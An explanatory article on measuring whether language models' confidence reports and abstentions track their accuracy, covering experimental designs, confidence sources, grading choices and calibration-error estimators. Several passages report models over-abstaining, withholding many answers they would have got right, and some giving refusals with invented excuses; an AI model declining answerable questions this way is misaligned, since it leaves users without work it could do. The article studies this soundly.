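# Evaluating whether a model's confidence and abstentions track its accuracy

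## Confidence, accuracy and the option not to answer

A model that answers questions can also report its confidence in each answer, and under some rules it can decline to answer. Evaluating its confidence means comparing these reports and refusals with how often the model is right. The subject is older than language models. Meteorologists, engineers and psychologists worked out much of it by studying weather forecasters, character-reading machines, students and monkeys.

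Confidence matters because people and programs act on it. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a diagnostic system that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 70%. A doctor who uses that number to choose a treatment needs about 70 of every 100 patients with the same score to have the disease. Software also relies on confidence when it passes on every answer above a cut-off and sends the rest to a person. Neither the doctor nor the program knows the right answer at the time, so they have to rely mostly on the model's confidence or its refusal to answer. Confidence that is too high lets errors through, and a model that declines too readily leaves people to redo work it would have got right.

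### What an evaluation records

The evaluation uses one record per question, containing the question, the model's answer and a confidence report, which is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. The model may state this number, or the evaluator may derive it from the model's outputs, for instance from the probability that a language model assigns to the option it picks. A grader then compares the answer with a reference answer and adds a correctness label, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If the rules allow declining, the record can contain an abstention instead of an answer. The model's coverage is the share of questions it answers.

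When a model abstains, there is no answer to grade. One remedy is to run the same questions in a forced-answer pass, where the model must answer everything, and again in a free pass, where it may abstain. The forced-answer pass shows what the model would have answered, and how confidently, on the questions it declines in the free pass.

Twenty invented questions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model answers all of them and uses only three levels of confidence:

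| Confidence report | Answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 |

Thirteen of the twenty answers are correct, so accuracy is 13/20 = 0.65. Mean confidence is (10 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3)/20 = 14.4/20 = 0.72. The confidence–accuracy gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.07. A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident. With only twenty questions, a model whose confidence was exactly right would often show a gap this large by chance, so a gap of this size is weak evidence of overconfidence unless the test is far longer.

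Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out in the gap. Suppose a different model gives ten answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 5 are right, and ten at 0.3, of which 7 are right. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the gap is zero, although both confidence levels are off by 0.4. Expected calibration error averages the size of the mismatch over groups of answers with similar confidence, so it would be 0.4 here.

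### Level, ranking and the decision to answer

A model's confidence can be good in three ways. It can be calibrated, which means that, for example, 80% of the answers given at confidence 0.8 are correct. It can discriminate, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. Finally, the model can act on its confidence, answering when it is high and abstaining when it is low. A model can do well on any one of these while failing the others.

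A model that gets 13 of 20 questions right and reports a confidence of 0.65 every time is perfectly calibrated, because 65% of its answers are correct. But it has no discrimination, so its confidence scores don't help a user find the seven wrong answers, and a program that applies a cut-off to them will accept either every answer or none.

A model that reports 0.99 confidence whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly, because a cut-off at 0.97 would accept every right answer and no wrong one. But if the model is right half the time, its mean confidence is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.5, a gap of 0.47. A user who takes its confidence literally will trust the answers at 0.95, all of which are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, make the same point about human memory with the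 example of a person who gives .41 to every correct answer and .40 to every incorrect one.

An evaluator who has learned from test data how the 0.99/0.95 model behaves can correct its reports by relabelling them as 1 and 0. Relabelling can't fix the model that always reports 0.65, because its reports don't distinguish one question from another.

A model with flawless confidence reports could still ignore them when deciding whether to answer, either by answering every question or by abstaining at random. Decisions can also follow confidence closely when the confidence itself barely tracks accuracy. Koriat and Goldsmith produced this second situation in an experiment with 30 students at the University of Haifa.

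The students took a general-knowledge test in both a forced and a free version, and half of them took the free version first. In the forced version they answered everything and rated their confidence. In the free version they gained a shekel for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer and neither gained nor lost by skipping. Among the ordinary questions the researchers mixed deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, for which many people confidently offer Sydney. The results were as follows, with the rank correlations running from −1 to 1:

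| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | .31 | .32 |
| Share correct | .28 | .12 |
| Rank correlation of confidence with being right | .90 | .26 |
| Rank correlation of confidence with choosing to answer | .95 | .88 |

The deceptive questions worsened both calibration and discrimination, yet the students trusted their confidence almost as much as before. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that people have nothing better to go by, because they have no direct access to whether an answer is correct. Abstentions that track confidence may therefore do little to prevent errors, so evaluators also need to check whether confidence tracks accuracy.

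When confidence is informative, the option to skip questions can raise the accuracy of the answers given but reduce the number of right answers. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had to answer every question of a five-option multiple-choice test got 63.5% right. With the option to skip, and the same one-shekel stakes, 84.4% of the answers they gave were right. But they answered only 47.3% of all the questions correctly, because they had also skipped some they would have got right.

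### Where the methods come from

The earliest work behind these evaluations is on probability forecasts of the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, cites papers on such forecasts from 1906 and 1920. Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau and worried that scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to forecast something other than what they believed in order to score better. He proposed taking the squared difference between each forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), adding these up over the possible outcomes and averaging over all occasions. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones, and a forecaster cannot expect to improve it by claiming more certainty than he has.

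The ten rain forecasts in Brier's worked example score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 0.3 every time, which gives a worse score of 0.42. Like the model that always reports 0.65, this forecaster gets the average level exactly right but is no help in deciding which day to carry an umbrella. Brier wrote that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is not enough to show how useful forecasts are, and that you also need to know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1.

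Research on abstention began separately, with machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a statistical decision problem, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the best system under those weights. Chow's rule, as it is now known, rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and by 1970 the theory included a general relation between the error and rejection rates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only if the system knows the class probabilities exactly, which in practice it never does. A machine that applies the rule to inaccurate probabilities will reject the wrong cases, much as the Haifa students did.

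Animals cannot state a percentage, so psychologists have to infer from their choices whether they monitor their own memory. The review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* describes experiments in which monkeys bet on their own performance. Other experiments let them decline a test. As Watson (2024) explains in *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, the animal either opts out for a fixed payoff or takes the test for a larger reward that it gets only if it succeeds. In one version, two rhesus monkeys studied an image on a touchscreen and then waited, often long enough to forget it. They could decline the memory test on two-thirds of the trials and had to take it on the rest. A monkey that can tell when it has forgotten should do better on the tests it chooses to take than on the tests it cannot avoid.

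Monkeys show this pattern. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, they avoided tests when their memory was poor, and later studies with other tasks confirmed the finding. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* reports the same advantage for chosen tests when monkeys had to remember which of two images came first. The evidence is not conclusive, because an animal could learn to decline the kinds of trials that tend to go badly without consulting its memory of the particular image. The same doubt applies to any system that abstains, including language models.

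With neural networks, researchers turned back to the confidence scores themselves. Wang credits Guo and colleagues with observing in 2017 that accurate modern networks are poorly calibrated and mostly overconfident. This happens because training keeps moving a network's predicted probabilities closer to the correct labels even after the network classifies its training examples correctly. From then on, training mainly pushes the probabilities towards certainty, and the network carries that certainty over to new examples, where its accuracy doesn't justify it. A network's accuracy is little indication of how well calibrated it is. Wang compares two networks with accuracies of 83.8% and 83.4%, trained with different objectives, and the slightly less accurate one is clearly better calibrated.

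Language models can produce answers, confidence reports and refusals, so researchers can study all three together. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) borrowed the forced-then-free design to test whether models act on their confidence. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 factual questions with four options each. When it had to answer, it got 63.7% right. When it had a fifth option to abstain, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and declined the remaining 56.6%.

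The model's confidence in the forced-answer pass predicted which questions it would decline far better than the questions' difficulty or wording did, which partly answers the doubt about the monkeys. Kumaran and colleagues then turned to Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model whose internal activity they could alter. When they pushed that activity in a "low confidence" direction, the model abstained on 66.5% of questions. Pushing it the other way cut abstention to 7.0%. This is strong evidence that something inside the model drives the choice, but that something may not be purely confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing trials on which the model strongly preferred a real option to the abstain option with trials on which it barely did, so the direction may also include a leaning towards abstention that is separate from confidence.

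GPT-4o also made fairly poor use of its confidence. The option to abstain raised its accuracy on the questions it answered from 63.7% to only 69.1%, and it gave up 337 right answers to avoid 229 wrong ones. The Haifa students started from almost the same accuracy on their multiple-choice test and reached 84.4%, though with different questions and with money at stake. On a separate set of questions, GPT-4o was more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one in about 90% of pairs, so weak discrimination does not explain its small gain. If its confidence ranked answers equally well on the test questions, and it had answered only the 43.4% on which it was most confident, at least 80% of those answers would have been right. A lower figure would require more than 10% of pairs to be misranked.

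Part of the shortfall may come from answers that changed between the two passes. The instructions for the free pass probably contributed too, because they included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option. GPT-4o may have declined some questions because of this warning.

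## Collecting answers, confidence reports and abstentions

An evaluator can collect these records from a real model by running the forced-answer pass, obtaining a confidence report for each answer, and then running the free pass. Kumaran and colleagues used this order with GPT-4o and three other models. In a separate request for each answer, they showed the model the question, the options and its own answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes running from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They offered the option to abstain only in the free pass, so it could not influence the confidence reports. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

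Ideally, the instructions for the two passes differ only in whether they permit the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) comes close, pairing an answer-only prompt with one that also tells the model to write "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Abstention rates depend on the prompt's wording as well as on the model. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up to the earlier study, removed a cautionary clause from the abstention prompt, and abstention rates fell overall.

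### What a free pass leaves out

Suppose the model from the twenty-question example declines the four questions on which its confidence is 0.3 and repeats its other sixteen answers. The free pass then contains 11 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 4 abstentions. This record would be the same whether abstaining avoided four wrong answers or lost four right ones. The forced-answer pass shows that two of the declined answers would have been right and two wrong. That is only slightly better than declining four questions at random, which would have lost 2.6 right answers on average.

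In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, a set that concentrates on little-known facts. When they asked only for an answer, 53.3% of the model's answers were wrong. When they told it to say "I don't know" if uncertain, 22.0% of its answers were wrong, but it answered only 29.0% of the questions. They then asked for a best guess after every abstention and found that the model had held back 53% of the right answers it could give.

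Zong and colleagues ran the free pass first and forced an answer only where the model had abstained. This saves requests, because questions the model answered don't need a second one. But the confidence reports for those questions then come from a prompt that offers abstention and, in their main method, states a payoff for it. An evaluator who wants to know how confident the model is without the option to abstain has to start with the forced-answer pass.

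A model may leave some questions unanswered even in a forced-answer pass. GPT-5 mini left 3% of the PopQA questions unanswered even when the prompt did not mention abstaining. The evaluator needs a rule for these replies, such as repeating the question once with a firmer instruction and counting a second refusal as wrong.

The model may also answer the same question differently in the two passes, because the prompt has changed or because it samples its words at random. Multiple-choice options should stay in the same order in both passes. Kumaran and colleagues reshuffled the options over 20 runs and found that accuracy and confidence varied with the order.

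Changed answers can make abstention look more useful than it was. Suppose one of the sixteen answers in the example changes from wrong to right in the free pass, so that 12 of 16 are right. Accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, but choosing which questions to answer raises it only to 69% (11/16). The rest of the rise comes from the changed answer. That answer also has no confidence report, because the report from the forced-answer pass was about the old answer. Evaluators should therefore publish the share of answers that changed, and judge the model's choice of which questions to answer by whether its forced answers were right.

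Kumaran's follow-up study keeps the answer fixed by showing the model its stored answer and asking whether to commit to it, which would show it to a fictitious user, or replace it with "I don't know". Judging a finished answer is not quite the same task as deciding whether to give one, so studies of the two tasks may give different results.

### Where the confidence number comes from

The table sets out five ways of obtaining a confidence report. The costs are on top of generating the answer once.

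| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | A request for a rating | A number or a labelled class | Text only | A few words, or one short request |
| Verbal hedges | The wording of the reply | A score from a second model that reads it | Text only | One request to the second model |
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the words of the answer | Their average, or the probability of the chosen option | Token probabilities | Almost none |
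| P(True) | The question, the answer and "true or false?" | The probability of "true" | Token probabilities | One short request |
| Agreement among samples | The same question, asked several times | The share of samples with the same answer | Text only | One full answer per extra sample |

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can read off the probability of the chosen letter. For longer answers, the probabilities of many tokens have to be combined. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n token probabilities. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71. Without the root, long answers would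 score low even when every token was probable, since a hundred tokens at 0.98 each multiply to only 0.13.

Token probabilities measure how likely the wording was, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is right. A model may have high confidence in a fact but spread probability over several good ways of phrasing it, which lowers the probability of each. P(True) avoids this problem by using a single token. The evaluator gives the model its own answer, prompts it to choose "true" or "false", and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence report. Both methods require the provider to release token probabilities, which Zong and colleagues could get for only one of their three models.

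Estimating confidence from agreement among samples requires no such access. If seven of ten samples give the same year, confidence in that year is 0.7. But ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, and somebody has to decide which answers count as the same, which is easy with option letters and numbers but much harder with sentences.

### How the methods compare

Tao and colleagues tested stated numbers, hedges and token probabilities as measures of confidence on 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. Every model took MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. Hedges gave the best results on both calibration and discrimination. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored the hedges by rating how certain each reply sounded.

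Some of this advantage may be spurious. Small models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and Llama 4 Maverick tended to rate these badly formed replies as highly uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the small models' uncertainty appeared to track their errors when the ratings reflected only a failure to follow the format. The researchers also excluded replies from which they could not extract a score, which makes a model look more accurate if badly formed replies are wrong more often.

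Tao and colleagues did not test agreement among samples, because it requires generating several answers to each question. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 open-weight models on seven datasets, most of them on science or mathematics. They scored the same stored answers with every method, so that differences in the answers couldn't distort the comparison. Only agreement over ten samples was well calibrated. Stated confidences clustered at a few high values. P(True) was often close to 1 whether the answer was right or wrong, and a method that multiplied token-level confidences together approached zero on long answers.

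Agreement between samples can still be a misleading measure of confidence, because a model that makes the same mistake in all ten samples gets a confidence of 1.0 in a wrong answer. Müller and colleagues saw no sign that this happened systematically, but they used only questions with option letters or numerical answers, which make samples easy to compare.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, make repeated sampling especially expensive. For that reason Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, left it out of their benchmark. They collected 347,496 chains of thought from six open-weight reasoning models with roughly 4 to 33 billion parameters. The test questions came from mathematics, finance, medicine, law and general reasoning. Besides stated confidence, they tested a range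 of small classifiers that they had trained to predict from a chain of thought whether the final answer was right. Some of the results were:

| Estimator | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states (one step at a time) | 0.197 | 0.598 |
| Classifier on token-probability statistics | 0.178 | 0.639 |
| Classifier on the full text | 0.160 | 0.672 |
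| Classifier on the full text and its division into steps | 0.148 | 0.670 |

Lower calibration error is better. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Stated confidence had the worst calibration error of the methods tested, but the comparison somewhat favored the classifiers. They learned from answers already marked right or wrong, so they could pick up how often each model was right on average, and the researchers tuned them partly for low calibration error. The reasoning models had neither advantage when they stated their confidence. The classifiers' lead was smaller on AUROC, which depends less on knowing average accuracy. Even the best classifier ranked a right answer above a wrong one only about two times in three.

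Token probabilities seem to predict accuracy better than stated confidence when a model answers without reasoning first, but less consistently when it reasons. Kumaran's follow-up study compared the two measures in four models answering without a chain of thought. AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.80 for the probability of the chosen option and between 0.51 and 0.68 for stated confidence. In the reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven comparisons. This is probably because a model with a long chain of thought has usually settled on an option before it writes the final letter, so the letter's probability is close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound.

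In the same study, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was right. Over 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. Token probabilities had no such difference on average.

This could simply be because the model applies a cut-off to its confidence, which would tie its decisions to confidence more closely than correctness can be tied. To check, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without a chain of thought, what remained still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect a readiness to stand by the answer that is separate from the evidence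 for it. As with the Haifa students, close agreement between confidence and abstention may have little to do with accuracy.

None of these comparisons tested both hedges and agreement among samples, so they don't establish which method is best overall. Where answers are easy to compare and collecting ten samples is feasible, agreement has the best evidence for calibration. A stated confidence number takes so little effort to collect that it is worth collecting anyway, along with token probabilities if they are available.

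### Timing, scales and round numbers

An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence in the same request as the answer or in a separate one afterwards. Zong and colleagues used a single request, while Kumaran and colleagues asked for confidence afterwards. Their models and questions also differed, so comparing the two studies can't show how much the timing matters. Asking for both at once saves a request, but asking for a rating may change the answer. Asking afterwards avoids this, though the model may then rate an answer it would no longer give. A pilot run of a few hundred questions in both formats would show whether the format changes accuracy or mean confidence.

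Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, studied the choice of scale by asking six models to report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its reports. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often, and was right on 85% of those questions.

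Dai and Wang then varied the scale, and 0–20 worked best for every model. They measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model did the task. This ratio is 1 when the confidence reports reflect all the information behind the answers. Moving from 0–100 to 0–20 raised the ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. The gain was the same when they made sampling more random and, for GPT-5.2, when they reworded the prompt.

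The 0–5 scale gave the worst results, but this may be partly because the calculation counted only reports above 0.9 or 0.95 as high confidence. On a 0–5 or 0–10 scale, only the top value exceeds either cut-off.

Models still favored round numbers when asked to report confidence on unusual scales. On a scale of 0–73, GPT-5.2 gave a multiple of five 76.8% of the time. On a scale of 3–38, some models often gave numbers outside the limits, and 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's replies were well outside them. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made all six models' reports less informative, because the reports stayed bunched near 100.

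Confidence reports can be unusable when they cluster on a few values. In Kumaran's follow-up study, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so its reports were hardly any use for distinguishing one answer from another. Asking the same model for a labelled class instead of a number gave usable reports on the same questions. Evaluators should check how often each value occurs before they calculate anything from the reports.

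### Grading the answers

The evaluator still has to decide which answers are right. Exact matching compares the reply with the reference answer character by character. This is reliable for option letters, but in free text it would mark "JFK" wrong if the reference answer is "John F. Kennedy". Many studies therefore use another language model to grade answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used text matching for multiple-choice questions and GPT-5-nano for open ones.

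A model grader is usually better than a rule-based one for open answers. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a model grader agreed with human-checked labels on 97.1% of a random sample of replies, against 83.8% for a rule-based grader. Model graders still make mistakes, and marking correct answers wrong makes the answering model look overconfident. Müller and colleagues avoided open questions partly because they could not have distinguished the grader's errors from the answering model's.

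Grading is harder when a reply is neither a plain answer nor a plain refusal. SimpleQA, a widely used set of about 4,000 short factual questions, has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Other studies have adapted its grading instructions. *SealQA* (2025) grades a reply that names Barack Obama's daughters as "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" as correct. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) grades a wrong statement as incorrect even if the model hedges. Under these rules, a hedged answer still counts as an attempt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts even a random guess as an attempt.

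By contrast, the grading prompt in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts expressing high uncertainty as abstaining, and a nearly identical prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) also counts "making assumptions". Either prompt could lead a grader to mark the hedged reply about Malia and Sasha as an abstention. Both are meant for tests that include unanswerable questions, where the model should express doubt, so they are a poor fit for a test in which every question has an answer.

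"Not attempted" also covers different replies in different studies. The grader in *Cortex* (2026) uses it for refusals and for replies too vague to make a factual claim. The grader in *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, uses it more narrowly and marks as incorrect gibberish, irrelevant answers, and refusals that rest on an invented excuse, such as a claim that no clear records exist.

The twenty-question example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in the free pass the model answers the ten questions at confidence 0.9 plainly, with 7 right. It hedges on the six at 0.7, along the lines of "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure", and 4 of these replies contain the right answer. It declines the four at 0.3, twice with an invented excuse. Three ways of coding the same twenty replies give:

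| Coding | Answered | Right | Accuracy on answered questions | Right out of all 20 | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged replies count as answers | 16 | 11 | 69% | 55% | 20% |
| Hedged replies count as abstentions | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| Hedged replies count as answers, invented excuses as wrong answers | 18 | 11 | 61% | 55% | 10% |

The same responses give an abstention rate of 10% or 50%, depending on whether hedges count as abstentions. Counting them leaves the accuracy of the answers almost unchanged, but lowers the share of all questions answered correctly from 55% to 35%. It also raises the gap between confidence and accuracy on the answered questions from 0.14 to 0.20, because confidence was closer to accuracy for the answers at 0.7 than for those at 0.9.

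Evaluators can avoid much of this ambiguity by telling the model to abstain with a fixed phrase or a separate option, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their fifth option. For replies that are still unclear, it helps to record the answer separately from whether the model stands by it, so that anyone can recode the data without grading it again. Evaluators should fix the coding rules before they know the results, because they could otherwise choose the row of the table that favours the model they prefer.

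The reference answers can also be faulty. SimpleQA's original grader required numerical answers to match the reference to the last significant figure. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version, gives each numerical question its own range of acceptable answers, so a reasonable approximation no longer counts as an error.

Wrong reference answers distort the results most where confidence is high. Suppose a model is right on 98% of the answers it gives at confidence 0.98, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. The model will appear to be wrong about 5% of the time, more than double its true error rate of 2%, and most of those apparent errors will be mistakes in the answer key. In the twenty-question example, correcting one wrong reference answer at confidence 0.9 would raise accuracy from 65% to 70% and shrink the gap from 0.07 to 0.02.

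Confident answers that the grader marked wrong are the best place to look for faulty reference answers. But an evaluator who checks only those will find only corrections in the model's favour, so they should also check a sample of the answers marked right.

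## Measuring calibration error

Once the answers are graded, the evaluator can compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level in a reliability diagram. For the twenty-question example, the evaluator groups the answers by reported confidence and plots one point per group, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct answers on the vertical axis. The three points are (0.9, 0.70), (0.7, 0.67) and (0.3, 0.50). A perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. This model is overconfident at 0.9 and 0.7, where its points lie below the diagonal, and underconfident at 0.3, where its point lies above it.

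The diagram should also show how many answers each point represents. The point at 0.3 represents only four, so one answer graded differently would move it up or down by 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the vertical distance from each point to the diagonal, averaged with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

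Here n is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in group k, and the other two terms are the group's mean confidence and accuracy. The confidence–accuracy gap is the same sum without the absolute value.

| Group | Share of answers | Confidence − accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
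| 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.200 | 0.040 | −0.040 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.150 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.15 but the gap is only 0.07, because the underconfidence at 0.3 adds to the ECE but cancels part of the overconfidence at 0.9 and 0.7 when the gap is calculated. Publishing overconfidence and underconfidence separately is useful. Here they are 0.11 and 0.04, and their sum is the ECE and their difference is the gap. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, also split calibration error this way, but they use the two terms differently for confidence below 0.5. They would call the answers at 0.3 overconfident, because the model was too sure that they were wrong.

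Some evaluators square the distances, average them and take the square root, which gives the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. In the example, it is 0.168. It is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) uses the squared version because it reacts more strongly to very badly calibrated predictions, which tend to do the most harm. Papers call both measures "calibration error", so a reported figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

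### Why small samples inflate the error

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group, so chance differences don't cancel out across groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, all with confidence very close to 0.7, and the evaluator splits them into ten groups of ten. On average, seven answers in each group are right, but one group may have five right answers and another nine, and both differences increase the measured miscalibration.

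For a group of n answers with true accuracy p, the average distance between observed and true accuracy is about √(2p(1−p)/(πn)) under the normal approximation. With ten groups of 10 answers each and p = 0.7 in every group, this distance is about 0.12, so a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.12. With 1,000 answers in the same ten groups, the measured ECE falls to 0.04, and with 10,000 to 0.01.

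The twenty-question example has the same problem. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, so that answers at 0.9 confidence had a 90% chance of being correct and so on, its ECE on twenty questions would average 0.117 and would reach 0.15 or more about a third of the time. An ECE of 0.15 is therefore no evidence that the model is miscalibrated.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an exact result for the expected squared error of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K groups of equal width and n answers, it is K/(6n), apart from a factor very close to 1 unless there are few answers per group. For ten groups and 100 answers this is 0.017, and its square root is 0.13. This bias depends on the number of answers per group, so adding groups to get a more detailed diagram increases it.

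### Choosing the groups

Confidence reports such as token probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1, so the evaluator has to choose where to divide them into groups. The most common choice is 15 groups of equal width. The alternative is to sort the answers by confidence and split them into groups with the same number of answers.

Roelofs and colleagues compared equal-width and equal-count groups on simulated data with a known true error. They fitted two curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, one for how often each level of confidence occurred and one for how accuracy changed with confidence, then drew simulated answers from these curves. Equal-count groups gave a less biased estimate with every grouping method they tried. Most of the classifiers were highly confident on most images, so equal-width groups put nearly all the answers in the top group and left too few in the lower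 ones to measure accuracy well. Language models also tend to report high confidence, so equal-count groups should help with them.

Using too few groups can also hide miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same group cancel out. In the twenty-question example, splitting the sorted list into two groups of ten combines the answers at 0.3 with those at 0.7. That group has a mean confidence of 0.54 and an accuracy of 0.6, and the ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.13. With a single group, the ECE falls to 0.07, which is the gap between overall mean confidence and overall accuracy.

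Grouping therefore lowers the estimate while chance variation raises it, and the evaluator usually can't tell which effect is larger. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived limits on both. For equal-width groups, the total error of the estimate is on average at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2/n)

where B is the number of groups and L is the fastest rate at which accuracy changes with confidence. More groups shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The best number of groups grows with the cube root of n, so eight times as many answers justify only twice as many groups. The remaining error also shrinks with the cube root, which means that halving it takes eight times as many answers.

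Debiased estimators try to remove the error that comes from chance. If a group has m answers and observed accuracy a, the sampling variance of its accuracy is about a(1−a)/(m−1). The estimator subtracts this from the group's squared distance before averaging. In the twenty-question example, the average squared distance is 0.028 and the average correction is 0.042, so the debiased estimate is −0.013. A squared error can't be negative, so the evaluator would report it as zero. This agrees with the earlier calculation that chance alone could easily have produced these results.

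Roelofs and colleagues proposed another method, the monotonic sweep, which chooses the number of groups from the data. It starts with two equal-count groups, then tries three, four and so on, as long as accuracy never falls from one group to the next as confidence rises. When accuracy does fall, the method goes back to the previous number of groups, on the assumption that the groups have become too small to trust.

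In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the average bias of the sweep method was 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimator, and the gap was largest when there were few answers. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models. Both did better than the usual equal-width ECE. The choice of measure can also affect which method is used to correct a classifier's confidence. The researchers used each measure to choose among three correction methods for ten classifiers. They chose the best one for seven classifiers when using the sweep method and for three when using the usual ECE, but they determined which was best from curves they had fitted themselves.

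The sweep method assumes that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Roelofs and colleagues justify this by how classifiers learn their probabilities in training, but that argument doesn't obviously apply to a number that a language model writes as text. If a model is right less often when it reports 1.0 than when it reports 0.95, the sweep may stop early and hide the problem the evaluator is looking for.

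Dai and Wang found that stated confidences also come in large blocks of identical values. Equal-count groups would split some of these blocks, so the result would depend on the order of the tied answers in the file. It is simpler to give each common value its own group and merge rare values with their neighbours, by a rule fixed in advance.

### When a tiny change in confidence changes the score

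ECE can also change greatly when a model's confidence changes only slightly, a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose a test has two equally common questions, and a model always gets one right and the other wrong. If it reports 0.5 for both, half its answers at 0.5 are right and the ECE is zero. If it instead reports 0.51 for the question it gets right and 0.49 for the other, accuracy is 1 at confidence 0.51 and 0 at confidence 0.49, so the ECE is 0.49.

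If the model instead reports 0.49 for the question it gets right and 0.51 for the one it gets wrong, the ECE is 0.51. A change of 0.01 in confidence therefore raises the ECE from 0 to about 0.5, whether it makes the reports more informative or makes them misleading.

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024) worked out when such jumps occur in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. If the number of possible questions is finite, a jump can occur only if the model gives the same confidence to at least two questions with different chances of a right answer. They point out that such cases are a vanishingly small share of all the sets of confidences a model could report. But language models that favor round numbers often give the same confidence to many different questions, so the result is less reassuring for stated confidence than for probabilities with many decimal places.

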